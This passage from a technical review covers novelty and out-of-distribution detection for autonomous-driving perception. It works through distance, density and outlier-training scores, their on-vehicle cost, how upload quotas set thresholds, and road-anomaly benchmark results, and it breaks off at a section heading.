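The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. For example, suppose a network has only two features, with the car mean at (0, 0) and the pedestrian mean at (6, 6). Within each class, both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The network then receives two new objects.

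| Object | Features | Squared straight-line distance to car mean | d² to cars | d² to pedestrians | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2) | 8 | 4.4 | 17.8 | 4.4 |
| B | (2, −2) | 8 | 40 | 80 | 40 |

For object A, the distance to the cars is (4 + 4 − 2 × 0.8 × 2 × 2) / 0.36 = 4.4. For B, the last term changes sign, which gives 14.4 / 0.36 = 40. Both objects are the same straight-line distance from the car mean, but only A deviates in the way cars normally do.

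If the features are Gaussian, d² follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per feature. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (2020) uses this to convert the distance into a bounded confidence. With two features, 5% of familiar objects would have a d² above 5.99, so a threshold there would flag B and pass A. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of features, and with 2,048 features a familiar object would typically have a d² of around 2,048. Small departures from the Gaussian shape can add up over that many features, which is a reason to set the threshold from held-out data.

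Lee and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on images of house numbers. At a threshold that flagged 5% of CIFAR-10 images as novel, softmax confidence detected 32.5% of the house numbers and the basic Mahalanobis score detected 54.5%. Detection rose to 96.4% after they added a small, calculated perturbation to each input and combined the distances from several layers, with weights fitted on validation samples. Much of the gain therefore came from these additions. Müller and Hein proposed a simpler improvement, which scales every feature vector to length 1 before fitting the Gaussians. *MahaVar* (2026) builds on this method because the scaled features fit the Gaussian assumption better.

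The nearest-neighbour score doesn't assume that the training features form clusters of a particular shape. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales each image's feature vector to length 1 and scores a new image by the straight-line distance from its vector to the k-th nearest training vector. For example, if the new vector is (1, 0) and the training vectors are (0.96, 0.28), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), the distances are 0.28, 0.63 and 0.89, so with k = 2 the score is 0.63. Using the k-th neighbour instead of the closest keeps one stray training image from making a strange input look familiar. The method must store the training features and search them for each new image.

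*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) proposes a score intended to avoid both the Gaussian assumption and the search. The score measures how much adding the new input to a class would increase that class's diversity. The method stores only the main direction of each class's features and the strength of that direction. The score kept its performance when computed from 1% of the training data, but the tests used general photographs, not driving scenes.

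### Reconstruction error and probability density

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image x into a short code and rebuilds an image x̂ from that code. Engineers train it only on normal data and use the rebuilding error, ‖x − x̂‖², as the novelty score, because the network should rebuild unfamiliar content badly. But the error also depends on the image's complexity. A plain grey crate on grey asphalt can be easy to rebuild even if no training image contained a crate, while the leaves of an ordinary tree are hard to rebuild exactly.

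A normalizing flow gives an actual probability density. It transforms a complicated distribution into a standard Gaussian through a series of reversible steps, and it keeps account of how much each step stretches or squeezes space. In the version that Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, use, each step splits the vector into two parts, x₁ and x₂, and computes

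y₁ = x₁,  y₂ = x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁)

where s and t are small neural networks. The log-density of x is the Gaussian log-density of y plus the sum of the s values. If x = (1, 3), s = ln 2 and t = −5, then y = (1, 1) and the log-density is −2.84 + 0.69 = −2.15. The novelty score is the negative of this number.

Training a density model directly on camera pixels and flagging images with low density can fail badly. Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2019 that a normalizing flow trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assigned higher density to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

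A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose every pixel value in the training images varies independently around a mean of 0 with variance 1, and a density model learns this perfectly. Foreign images have the same mean but a variance of only 0.25, because they are smoother. Their average log-density is higher by ½ × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375 per pixel value, or about 1,150 for a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values. The model's densities are correct, since density is highest near the mean, but in so many dimensions almost no training image has all its values near the mean. Nalisnick and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the house numbers, whose pixel values have a similar mean to those of CIFAR-10 but vary less. Fog also smooths an image, so a pixel-density model could rate a foggy street as more normal than the clear streets in its training data.

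Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson found in 2020 that normalizing flows trained on raw images mainly learn how neighbouring pixels relate to each other. Those relations are much the same in any photograph, so the density a flow assigns to an image depends little on what the image shows. They separated familiar from unfamiliar images better by training the flow on features from a pretrained image network, because such features already describe content. Waymo researchers have used a flow on detector features to find rare objects for labelling.

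Density can still be unreliable when it is estimated on features. Hölle and colleagues point out that the density of the normal data alone can mislead when known and unknown objects have similar features. The flow also cannot recover a difference that the feature network has discarded.

### Training against sample outliers

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2019, shows the network examples of abnormal inputs during training. As *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes it, the loss pushes the softmax output on these examples towards an even split, so that with three classes each gets one third. Liu and colleagues apply the idea to energy. Their loss penalises training images whose energy rises above one limit and outliers whose energy falls below another:

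L = max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, an energy-based network fine-tuned on outliers missed 3.3% of foreign images on average, compared with 8.5% for the softmax version and 33.0% for energy without fine-tuning. The outliers came from a large collection of web images, separate from the test sets.

The training that produces these gains also changes what the score measures. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that energy training is ideally equivalent to training a two-way classifier to separate normal images from the sample outliers. That classifier has no examples of images unlike both groups, so its output for such images is unreliable.

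Hölle and colleagues use the two-way classifier explicitly. They leave the segmentation network unchanged, extract a feature vector for every pixel, and train an evidential classifier to estimate the probability p that the vector comes from a pasted foreign object. The likelihood ratio, or how much more probable the feature is among outliers than among normal pixels, is then estimated as p / (1 − p). For example, a p of 0.9 gives a ratio of 9.

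The ratio helps with rare but known classes. Suppose the features of a bicycle and a sofa both have a density of 0.001 in the normal data, so both get the same density score. If their densities among outliers are 0.0005 and 0.02, the ratios of outlier density to normal density are 0.5 and 20, so only the sofa has a high ratio.

Object detectors need a different kind of outlier exposure because they learn in training to treat anything unlabeled as background. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) added an "unknown" class and trained it on synthetic objects. They used ChatGPT to list objects that are unusual in street scenes, painted them over existing objects or onto free road with an image generator, and checked each result with a second detector that finds objects from a text description.

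The check matters because the generator sometimes added nothing, or replaced a car with another car instead of a penguin. Without the check, the training set would have contained cars labelled "unknown". Ilyas and colleagues found that the quality of these labels affected performance more than the number or kind of generated objects. On one road-obstacle benchmark, their detector found 474 of 557 objects, while a detector trained only on the original classes found 142. Their detector's accuracy on known classes fell slightly.

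### What is new, and where in the image

Researchers distinguish two kinds of novelty. In a semantic shift, the scene contains a kind of object that the training data lack, such as a sofa on the road. In a covariate shift, the objects are familiar but look different because of rain, darkness or a new camera. An operator would respond to these differently, since a sofa may call for a new class or a few hundred labelled examples, while rain may call for thousands of ordinary scenes recorded in wet weather. The operator can't tell from a single novelty score which kind of shift has occurred.

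The choice between scoring whole images, pixels or objects matters just as much. A whole-image score suits conditions that affect every part of the image, but it can miss a small object. An obstacle 50 pixels wide and 50 high covers about 0.12% of a 2,048 × 1,024 camera image, so it barely changes an average over all pixels. Scoring each pixel avoids this dilution and shows where the obstacle is, but software must still turn the resulting map into a decision about the scene. Scoring objects gives the most usable result, a box with a novelty score, but Ilyas and colleagues note that a detector may return no box for an unknown object.

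Keser and colleagues applied novelty scores from a segmentation network, trained on Cityscapes, to whole images, and two established scores did poorly. Energy had an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.50 on real obstacles, artificial objects, dense artificial fog and artificial rain, which is no better than guessing. The nearest-neighbour score ranged from 0.42 to 0.68. The difference between scoring images and scoring pixels may explain these two results. GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients, reached 0.98 on the fog and 0.99 on the rain but 0.45 on the artificial objects. Results from classifying small, centred photographs evidently do not carry over to street scenes.

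Some detectors score a stretch of driving without using images. In *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*, Le, Manhardt and colleagues (2025) cut 100 hours of European test drives into six-second windows and described each by features such as relative change of speed, weather, road type and collision risk. Their isolation forest repeatedly splits the windows at random until each is alone, which takes fewer splits for unusual windows. The score is 2^(−h/c), where h is the average number of splits and c is the number expected for the sample size. For samples of 256 windows, c is about 10.2, so a window isolated after five splits scores 0.71 and a typical one about 0.5. They had no labelled anomalies, so they compared the scores with hand-written rules on the same features, such as hard braking on a wet road. Agreement with those rules is weak evidence that the score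 finds unusual windows the rules miss.

### Features from foundation models

A perception network learns features that separate the classes in its training set, and these may poorly describe an object outside those classes, such as a sofa. Recent detectors therefore take features from vision foundation models, which are large networks trained on very broad image collections. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, and DINOv2 on 142 million unlabeled images. These detectors don't need access to the perception network's internals, so they can also work with a supplier's closed system.

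Keser and colleagues ran the Cityscapes training images through several such models, fitted a density to the resulting features, and used it to score new images. The table gives the percentage of abnormal images that a flow fitted to these features missed when it flagged 5% of normal ones. Grounding DINO detects objects from text descriptions, but Keser and colleagues used only its image encoder.

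| Abnormal images | Grounding DINO (Swin-B) | CLIP (ResNet-50x64) | DINOv2 (ViT-L/14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles on the road | 16 | 37 | 54 |
| Artificial objects in Cityscapes images | 2 | 43 | 63 |
| Light artificial fog | 36 | 67 | 88 |
| Dense artificial fog | 0 | 21 | 70 |
| Real rain | 35 | 22 | 67 |
| Real snow | 4 | 3 | 38 |

No model in the table does well on every condition. Grounding DINO caught all the artificial rain, which put drops on the lens, but missed a third of the real rain, which only changed the surroundings. DINOv2 features missed most of the fog at both densities. One plausible reason is that DINOv2's training makes its features stable when appearance changes, which helps it recognise a car in fog but makes the fog itself harder to detect.

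The broad training mattered most for new objects. A Swin-B network trained only on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, missed 53% of the artificial objects, while the Grounding DINO version missed 2%. The two were close on artificial rain, missing 5% and 2% respectively.

The object results need some caution because a score for the whole image does not show whether the obstacle caused the flag. The real obstacles come from a separate dataset, Lost and Found, recorded under conditions similar to those in Cityscapes but on other streets, so the score could separate the two datasets partly by their streets. The artificial objects sit in Cityscapes scenes, which removes that difference, but the image generator that painted them may leave traces in the images.

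### Comparing a scene with a store of normal scenes

In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025) look for a different kind of novelty, familiar things in a combination that makes no sense. Their examples are two reported Tesla incidents. In one, the car detected traffic lights carried on a truck as active signals, and in the other, it braked for a stop sign printed on a billboard.

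The method stores scenes that the vehicle handled safely. DINOv2 divides each image into 256 patches and converts each patch into an embedding, a vector of 384 numbers. The software compares each patch of a new image with the stored patches by cosine similarity and gives the patch a high score if its best match is poor. The printed formula also takes the best match over the new image's own patches, which would score a scene by its most familiar part, but the paper's heat maps clearly show a separate score for each patch. A second version first outlines objects with two other models, OWLv2 and SAM2, and averages the embeddings inside each outline. A filter then deletes small isolated regions.

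To set the threshold, the software scores each normal scene against the rest of the store and takes a high quantile of the scores. It leaves out all images from that scene's drive, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and would make the threshold too low.

Ronecker and colleagues compared both versions with GPT-4o, a vision-language model, in the CARLA driving simulator. GPT-4o received each image with instructions to assess every object in it. The figures are percentages of frames.

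| Detector | Abnormal frames caught | Normal frames flagged | Truck with traffic lights caught | Stop sign on billboard caught | Foreign object caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33 | 3 | 30 | 12 | 62 |
| Patch embeddings with filter | 36 | 36 | 37 | 4 | 57 |
| Object embeddings with filter | 44 | 17 | 54 | 17 | 37 |

Over the full dataset, the patch version flagged normal and abnormal frames equally often, so its flags carried no information. The object version did better. The paper rates it as comparable to GPT-4o because its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 0.51 and GPT-4o's was 0.47. But F1, like precision, falls as anomalies become rarer. If one frame in 1,000 were abnormal, the object version would raise about 170 false flags per 1,000 frames and GPT-4o about 30, too many for either to be practical as the only filter on a fleet's recordings.

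The patch version responded mainly to things that looked new. In one scene with a Tesla Cybertruck carrying traffic lights, it marked the truck, which was absent from the store, but not the lights. Its false alarms included clumps of vegetation and unusual buildings, though a larger store might prevent these errors. The object version often flagged whole street lamps, partly because OWLv2 detected the same lamp several times in the simulated images and SAM2 then cut it into fragments.

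A larger store would not help with the billboard, because stop signs and billboards both occur in normal scenes and each patch therefore has a good match. The scores for this case were close to those of ordinary objects. Comparing parts separately ignores how they relate, and Ronecker and colleagues suggest representing the scene as a graph of connected objects instead. The best threshold differed between the three kinds of anomaly.

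GPT-4o can in principle reason about the relation, but it classified the billboard as normal because it considered the sign a useful safety reminder. In another frame it flagged the truck with traffic lights because the truck stood at an odd angle, which would count as a hit in the table. Its answers can also take several seconds. Ronecker and colleagues describe a 2024 system by Sinha and colleagues that limits such delays by running a fast embedding-based detector on every frame and calling the slow language model only when the detector raises an alarm.

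## How are these scores computed and thresholded on a moving vehicle?

A camera that records 10 frames a second gives the car's computer 100 milliseconds per frame, and the driving software takes priority. A score that only helps to collect data has to be computed in whatever time remains. The car also can't keep everything for a data centre to sort later. *The Smart Black Box* (Yao and Atkins, 2019) puts the raw output of an automated vehicle's sensors at up to 1 gigabyte per second, or 7.2 terabytes for a two-hour drive. Mobile bandwidth varies along a route with line of sight, infrastructure and traffic, according to *Trip Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Wireless Data Transfer Needs* (2023).

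### The cost of each score

Running several networks, or one network several times, takes the most computation. The table gives the time per frame in three published tests. The camera figures are converted from the frame rates in *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. The lidar figures come from *LiDAR-MIMO* (Pitropov, Huang and colleagues, 2022). Yang and colleagues timed only the decoder, the last part of their detector, because all their variants share the earlier part.

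| Test | Method | Milliseconds per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Camera detector, Titan V graphics card | Single network | 45 |
| | Five-member ensemble | 165 to 299 |
| | Ten dropout runs | 383 to 452 |
| Lidar detector, Titan Xp graphics card | Single network | 36 |
| | Four-member ensemble | 112 |
| | Four dropout runs | 100 |
| | One network with two output heads | 45 |
| Camera decoder only, A6000 graphics card | Single decoder | 10.7 |
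| | Five decoders, one after another | 53.4 |
| | Five dropout patterns in parallel | 18.4 |
| | Five query groups in parallel | 18.4 |

In the lidar test, preparing the point cloud takes 16 ms, the first stage of the network 4 ms, and the rest 20 ms. A four-member ensemble prepares the data once and runs the whole network four times, which takes 16 + 4 × (4 + 20) = 112 ms. Four dropout passes take 16 + 4 + 4 × 20 = 100 ms, because the dropout layers come late in the network and the first stage's output can be reused. The network with two heads runs only once, in 16 + 4 + 25 = 45 ms, because its training makes the heads behave like two separate networks. But it gives only two predictions to compare, and Pitropov and colleagues found that their detectors lacked the capacity for a third.

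Merging the boxes also takes time. One method in the camera test leaves the detector unchanged and measures the spread of the duplicate boxes that detectors normally discard, but it still took 66 ms instead of 45 ms.

All of these are desktop or workstation cards. On two small embedded boards, Nvidia's Jetson TX2 and Nano, *The Benefit of the Doubt* (2021) found Monte Carlo dropout 20 to 28 times slower than its own single-pass method, and ensembles two to eight times slower. With more than five ensemble members, the Nano ran short of memory and began swapping data to storage. The delay also changes while the car drives. *Sardino* (2022) measured ensembles on a larger embedded board and found that the number of members set the range of the delay, while other programs running at the same time determined where in that range it fell.

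Running ensemble members in parallel reduces latency but not total computation. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Deep Multi-Comprehension Ensemble* (2024), three small networks running in parallel took 9.4 ms, compared with 9.3 ms for one, on an A100, a data-centre GPU with capacity to spare. Dropout remains attractive despite the extra computation because engineers can add it to an already trained network (*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, 2025).

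Scores computed from the logits, such as the maximum softmax probability and the energy score, take almost no extra computation. Feature distances take more. For the Mahalanobis distance with 2,048 features, the software multiplies each object's feature vector by one fixed matrix, which takes about 4.2 million multiplications, and then compares the result with the class means, which adds little. A hundred objects need about 420 million multiplications, a small fraction of the many billions in a typical detector.

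A nearest-neighbour search is far heavier if the store is large. One million stored vectors of 2,048 numbers occupy 8.2 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and comparing 100 objects with all of them takes about 205 billion multiplications. Keeping 10,000 vectors divides both figures by 100. If the features come from a foundation model rather than from the detector, the car also has to run that second network. (These are counts of arithmetic. The delay on a real board also depends on how fast it can move the data.)

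A score used only to choose which data to save can arrive late, as long as the computer keeps up on average, and it can skip frames. The slowest dropout variant in the table can score about two frames a second, or one in five, if nothing else is using the graphics card. An object visible for 0.3 seconds then has a 60% chance of appearing in a scored frame.

### From a frame to an upload

*A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (Reis, Rigoll and colleagues, 2026) describes a research design for the software around the score. One component keeps a continuously updated cache of sensor and vehicle data. Separate triggers check the cache, each testing a yes-or-no condition at its own rate. If any trigger fires, the logger saves the cache with the names of the triggers that fired. Ten triggers that are each allowed to fire twice per drive can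 therefore produce 20 clips.

An uncertainty trigger first has to reduce the scores of all objects in a frame to one number. Taking the maximum preserves the score of a single uncertain object, but it selects crowded scenes more often. If each object independently has a 1% chance of scoring above the threshold, a frame with five objects triggers 4.9% of the time and a frame with 50 triggers 39% of the time. Averaging can hide a single uncertain object. One object with an uncertainty of 0.9 among 29 objects at 0.05 gives an average of 0.08, close to that of an ordinary frame. Under either rule, an object for which the detector returned no box does not affect the result.

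The software then combines the scores of neighbouring frames, for example by averaging five of them or by requiring that three of five exceed the threshold. This removes isolated spikes, but some of those spikes may be the brief errors the operator wants to see.

When the combined score crosses the threshold, the car saves the seconds before and after the event, so it must hold recent data at all times. Ten seconds before and ten after, at 1 gigabyte per second, make a 20-gigabyte clip. Twenty such clips would take 89 hours to upload at 10 megabits per second. Compressed video from one camera is much smaller. Yao and Atkins report that the driving dataset BDD100K takes up 1.8 terabytes for 1,100 hours. At that rate, the same 20 clips would total about 180 megabytes and upload in under two and a half minutes.

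However, Yao and Atkins showed that detection and segmentation networks could not reproduce their original results on heavily compressed images, even where a person could still make out the scene. An engineer who replays a heavily compressed clip through the network may therefore see an error that compression caused, or miss the one that triggered the flag.

Their recorder gives each frame a value between 0 and 1 according to how rare its event is (a cut-in, hard braking, a near-conflict or a crash), groups similar frames, and compresses low-value frames more. It keeps the clips in a queue sorted by value and deletes the least valuable when storage is full. Older recorders either stop writing or overwrite the oldest data, whatever it contains. The tests took place in a simulator and did not cover uploading. A successor, *Smart Black Box 2.0* (2021), replaces the four events with a score for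 anomalies in the video.

### How a quota sets the threshold

Suppose the operator allows each car 20 uploads per drive. A car that scores 10 frames a second for two hours scores 72,000 frames. If each upload comes from one frame, the threshold must let through only the top 20 frames, or 0.028%. The upload limit determines this threshold, so the threshold has no fixed relation to the chance that perception is wrong.

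High scores occur in runs because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene. A bus with unusual paintwork that waits in front of the car for 30 seconds appears in 300 frames, and all 20 uploads could show that bus. To avoid this, the software can save a clip around the highest-scoring frame, then ignore the clip's other frames when picking the next highest score. This makes the threshold much lower. If each event keeps the score high for 50 frames on average, 20 events take up 1,000 frames, or the top 1.4%. Grouping by time doesn't help with a billboard that the car passes every morning, so the software has to compare the content of the clips to catch such repeats.

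A car with a quota of 20 clips per drive can't know which clips score highest until the drive is over. If it uses a fixed threshold from earlier drives, it may fill the quota in the first snow shower and have no room for clips from the rest of the trip. A sorted queue like that of Yao and Atkins avoids this, but it returns 20 clips even from an uneventful motorway drive, while a car in a busy city discards clips with higher scores. An operator who wants the highest-scoring clips across the fleet has to rank all the cars' clips together, for instance by having each car upload its scores first and its video only on request.

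In either case, the quota fills no matter how well perception is working. The car returns 20 clips whether the drive had no errors or the detector missed every cyclist. An error that occurs in thousands of frames may even be harder to find than a rare one, because the scores of those frames help define what counts as ordinary.

*Asleep at the Wheel* (Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque, 2026) tested this kind of ranking on clips that people had marked as worth reviewing. It hid half of each image from a pretrained video network, trained a small second network to predict the features of the full image from the visible half, and used the prediction error as the novelty score. When most of the review-worthy clips came from the Waymo and BDD100K datasets and the routine ones from nuScenes, average precision was 0.89, against 0.50 for a random ranking. When all the clips came from nuScenes, it was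 0.29, against 0.24 for a random ranking.

The score mainly separated the datasets, with an AUROC of 0.965. A simple classifier trained with labels on the same features reached 0.50 on the nuScenes clips, so the features contained useful information that the novelty score did not capture. The study covers only one network and one way of hiding parts of the image, and a clip can be worth reviewing without containing a perception error. It does show that a score can rank clips well by how unusual they are and still be of little use to reviewers.

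### Resetting the threshold after an update

Waymo, BDD100K and nuScenes differ in sensor, resolution and colour grading, and a new camera in the fleet could plausibly raise novelty scores by introducing similar differences. A software update can also shift the scores. Retraining the network changes the level of its logits and therefore the energy score, and the old class means used to compute the Mahalanobis distance no longer describe the new network's features.

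Because the threshold is so far out in the tail, a small shift in the scores greatly changes how many frames exceed it. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the top 0.028% begins 3.45 standard deviations above the mean. An update that raises every score by one standard deviation increases the number of frames above the old threshold from 20 to about 510 per drive. An update that lowers every score by the same amount reduces it to about one frame every three drives, and the operator might mistake the drop for an improvement.

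After a software update, engineers can run the new version over stored ordinary drives and choose the threshold that again gives 20 events per drive. After a camera change, the stored drives no longer match what the cars record, so the cars have to score new drives for a while before they start uploading. The number of drives matters more than the number of frames, because a hundred drives contain 7.2 million frames but far fewer independent events.

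The same difficulty affects formal guarantees. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) set a novelty threshold with conformal prediction, a method that derives a guaranteed error rate from calibration examples. The standard method assumes that the order of the examples makes no difference, which is false for consecutive frames, so they adapted it to cover a whole run at once. They tested it on simulated aircraft that taxi by camera, with a network trained in clear morning weather. Recalibrating for new conditions took orders of magnitude fewer samples than they had used to train the network, but some had to show perception failing, and a fleet operator may not have such examples right after an update.

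### Scoring on the car or at the depot

*An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a pipeline that selects data on the car, then selects again from the stored data. It credits Tesla as the first company to propose selecting data on mass-produced cars, under the name "shadow mode". In this mode, software runs without controlling the car, and the system looks for differences between the software's output and the driver's actions.

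For the second selection, the driving software can run through a recording step by step, with checks at chosen points. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes choosing stored scenes that are outliers, fill gaps in a dataset, or improve the model on particular classes. Much of this is impossible on the car because it has no access to other cars' recordings.

Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Big Data to Fast Data* that a novelty detector on the vehicle also goes out of date, because it compares new scenes with a fixed reference until engineers have collected and labelled new data, retrained the model and redeployed it. Until then, every car will keep flagging a new kind of delivery robot, even if the fleet has already uploaded 500 clips of it. The researchers propose that the car keep a running summary of the dataset and score each scene by how much closer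 it would bring the dataset to a target mix. They have not yet shown that this works in real vehicles.

Heavy scoring methods are still slow when run at the depot. On the graphics card used in the camera test, the slowest dropout method would take nine hours to score the 72,000 frames from one camera on one drive, while a single network would take 55 minutes. Newer cards are faster, but cars have several cameras. Vision-language models take additional time for each question. In a small test on 35 images, Reis, Rigoll and colleagues found that such a model, which needed a separate run for every query, was the most accurate of three kinds of trigger but also the slowest.

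Test vehicles can bring full disks back to the depot to be searched, but a customer's car never uploads an error that has an ordinary score. To catch some of these errors, an operator can reserve one of the 20 uploads for a clip chosen at random. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each making one drive a day, would then collect 1,000 random clips a day. If perception went wrong in 1% of them, reviewers would find about ten errors a day, enough over a few weeks to estimate how many errors the trigger misses.

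## How well do the scores find unknown objects on the road?

An operator who uses a novelty score to choose what to upload needs to know whether the score can find unknown objects. Researchers have tested this mostly on public sets of street images that contain things a driving network has no class for, such as lost cargo or a deer.

### What the tests contain

Fishyscapes (2019) has two parts. For the Static part, Blum and colleagues pasted objects from unrelated datasets into street scenes. The Lost and Found part uses photographs of small obstacles on real streets.

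SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) has two tracks. The Anomaly Track covers objects from categories the network never saw in training, such as animals and unusual vehicles. The Obstacle Track covers anything lying on the road, whether or not the network knows its class. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, count 388 objects of 31 kinds in the Obstacle Track's 327 test images, which include night scenes and snow. A companion set, LostAndFound-NoKnown, has 1,043 images with 1,709 objects from only seven categories. Its camera, lighting and region match those of Cityscapes, the usual training set. The RoadAnomaly set consists of photographs from the web, many taken from heights and angles that no car camera has.

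For all of these, a method gives each pixel a score, which should be higher if the pixel belongs to an unknown object. The evaluation pools the pixels of all test images and computes average precision and FPR95, with unknown pixels as the positive class. A lower FPR95 therefore means fewer ordinary pixels wrongly flagged as unknown.

Large objects dominate pixel counts. A fallen mattress of 20,000 pixels outweighs a hundred pieces of debris of 150 pixels each, so SegmentMeIfYouCan also scores whole objects. For each real object, it takes all flagged regions that touch the object and divides the area they share with it by the combined area, leaving out pixels of other unknown objects. If an object covers 1,000 pixels and the flagged regions cover 600 of them plus 200 pixels of bare road, the result is 600 / 1,200, or 0.5. The object counts as found if this number exceeds a threshold, and a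 flagged region counts as a false alarm if too little of it lies on a real object. The final score is the F1 score averaged over several thresholds.

A method can do well on these measures without separating neighbouring objects, so it may mark a flock of sheep as one region. The OoDIS benchmark for anomaly instance segmentation requires a separate result for each object because tracking and planning need one.

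CODA (2022) tests ordinary object detectors, which return boxes, on 1,500 real driving scenes. Each scene has about four unusual objects, which people selected from automatically proposed candidates. Detectors trained on large driving datasets reached an average recall of at most 12.8% on these objects.

There are fewer lidar tests, and they are more recent. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) present what they believe is the first public road-anomaly dataset with densely labelled lidar points. It includes synchronised camera images and whole sequences, so researchers can test how detection changes with range. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) adds datasets that combine real scans with synthetic objects. As with Fishyscapes Static, a method may score well on them by detecting that an object is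 artificial.

### From softmax to the current leaders

Shoeb and colleagues compiled results for the Obstacle Track and LostAndFound-NoKnown. The table shows some of these results, in percent, with the year each method first appeared. "Sample outliers" means training included examples of foreign objects.

| Method | Sample outliers | Obstacle Track: average precision | FPR95 | Mean F1 | LostAndFound-NoKnown: average precision | FPR95 | Mean F1 |
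|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble (2017) | No | 1.1 | 77.2 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 82.0 | 2.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout (2016) | No | 4.9 | 50.3 | 1.1 | 36.8 | 35.6 | 13.0 |
| Maximum softmax probability (2017) | No | 15.7 | 16.6 | 6.3 | 30.1 | 33.2 | 10.3 |
| Maximized Entropy (2021) | Yes | 85.1 | 0.8 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 9.7 | 49.9 |
| RbA (2023) | Yes | 95.1 | 0.1 | 57.4 | 79.3 | 22.6 | 59.3 |
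| PixOOD (2024) | No | 88.9 | 0.3 | 50.8 | 85.1 | 4.5 | 44.4 |
| LR (2024) | Yes | 92.0 | 0.2 | 78.4 | 83.7 | 100.0 | 72.6 |

Softmax confidence, dropout and the ensemble all rank near the bottom. The ensemble flagged 82% of the ordinary pixels in LostAndFound-NoKnown when its threshold was set to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels. Shoeb and colleagues attribute the weak results of uncertainty methods to networks being overconfident on classes they have never seen. They add that predictive entropy also rises on ambiguous but familiar pixels, which makes those pixels hard to tell apart from real obstacles.

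The table's entries come from different networks, so it is not a clean comparison of scores. Shoeb and colleagues compared three scores more fairly by computing them on one modern network built on DINOv2 features. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, softmax entropy had an average precision of 36.9% and the largest logit reached 60.2%, consistent with the earlier point that softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Training on sample outliers made a much larger difference here than the choice of formula. It raised entropy's average precision to 85.4%, but lowered the network's accuracy on the known classes by about two percentage points.

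RbA is built on Mask2Former, a segmentation network that proposes regions and gives each one a probability for every class. From these it computes a score q_k per pixel and class, which behaves roughly like a separate yes-or-no answer for each class. The novelty score is

RbA = −Σ_k tanh(q_k)

A road pixel with q = 0.9 for "road" and 0 for every other class scores −0.72. A pixel on a lost suitcase with q = 0.05 for each of two classes and 0 for the rest scores −0.10, and this higher score means the pixel is treated as more novel. RbA used a version of the network with about 200 million parameters, which Shoeb and colleagues consider impractical for real-time use in a car.

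LR has the best mean F1 on both sets but an FPR95 of 100% on LostAndFound-NoKnown. It works on segments from the Segment Anything Model, which outlines an object only when given a prompt for it. If objects without a prompt make up more than 5% of the unknown pixels, no useful threshold can catch 95% of those pixels, which probably explains the 100% FPR95. An operator might still prefer LR because the objects it finds are whole and it produces few false regions.

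The likelihood-ratio method of Hölle and colleagues (2025), described earlier, had the lowest average FPR95 in the paper's own comparison, at 2.5%, and an average precision of 90.91%. Both figures are means over five datasets. FPR95 was 0.19% on the Obstacle Track, 0.49% on Fishyscapes Static, 1.20% on LostAndFound-NoKnown, 4.81% on RoadAnomaly and 5.82% on the Anomaly Track.

The claim of the lowest average needs a correction because many of the rival methods have results on only two, three or four of the five sets, and the paper averages whichever results are available. For UNO (2024), another method based on Mask2Former, it lists an average FPR95 of 3.52% and an average precision of 94.24%, but UNO's four individual results in the same table average 2.40% and 93.3%. On those four sets, the method of Hölle and colleagues averages 2.83% and 93.4%, so UNO has the lower false-positive rate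 and the two are nearly equal on average precision. UNO also trained on more street images and a broader collection of sample outliers, so the comparison does not settle which scoring method is better.

No method leads on every set. PixOOD, for example, has an FPR95 of 0.3% on the Obstacle Track and 54.3% on the Anomaly Track. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still compares methods on the same images, from Fishyscapes, both SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks and RoadAnomaly.

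Scores are much lower when a method has to return separate objects rather than a map of unusual pixels. On OoDIS, Ilyas and colleagues (2026) report an average precision of 57.6% on road obstacles, 29.4% on RoadAnomaly and 39.2% on Fishyscapes, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how well each box must fit. UGainS, which builds its objects from pixel-level uncertainty, reached 8.1%, 11.7% and 15.6% on the same datasets. Evidently, a method needs more than a good map of unusual pixels to pick out separate objects.

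### Why the pixel figures flatter the methods

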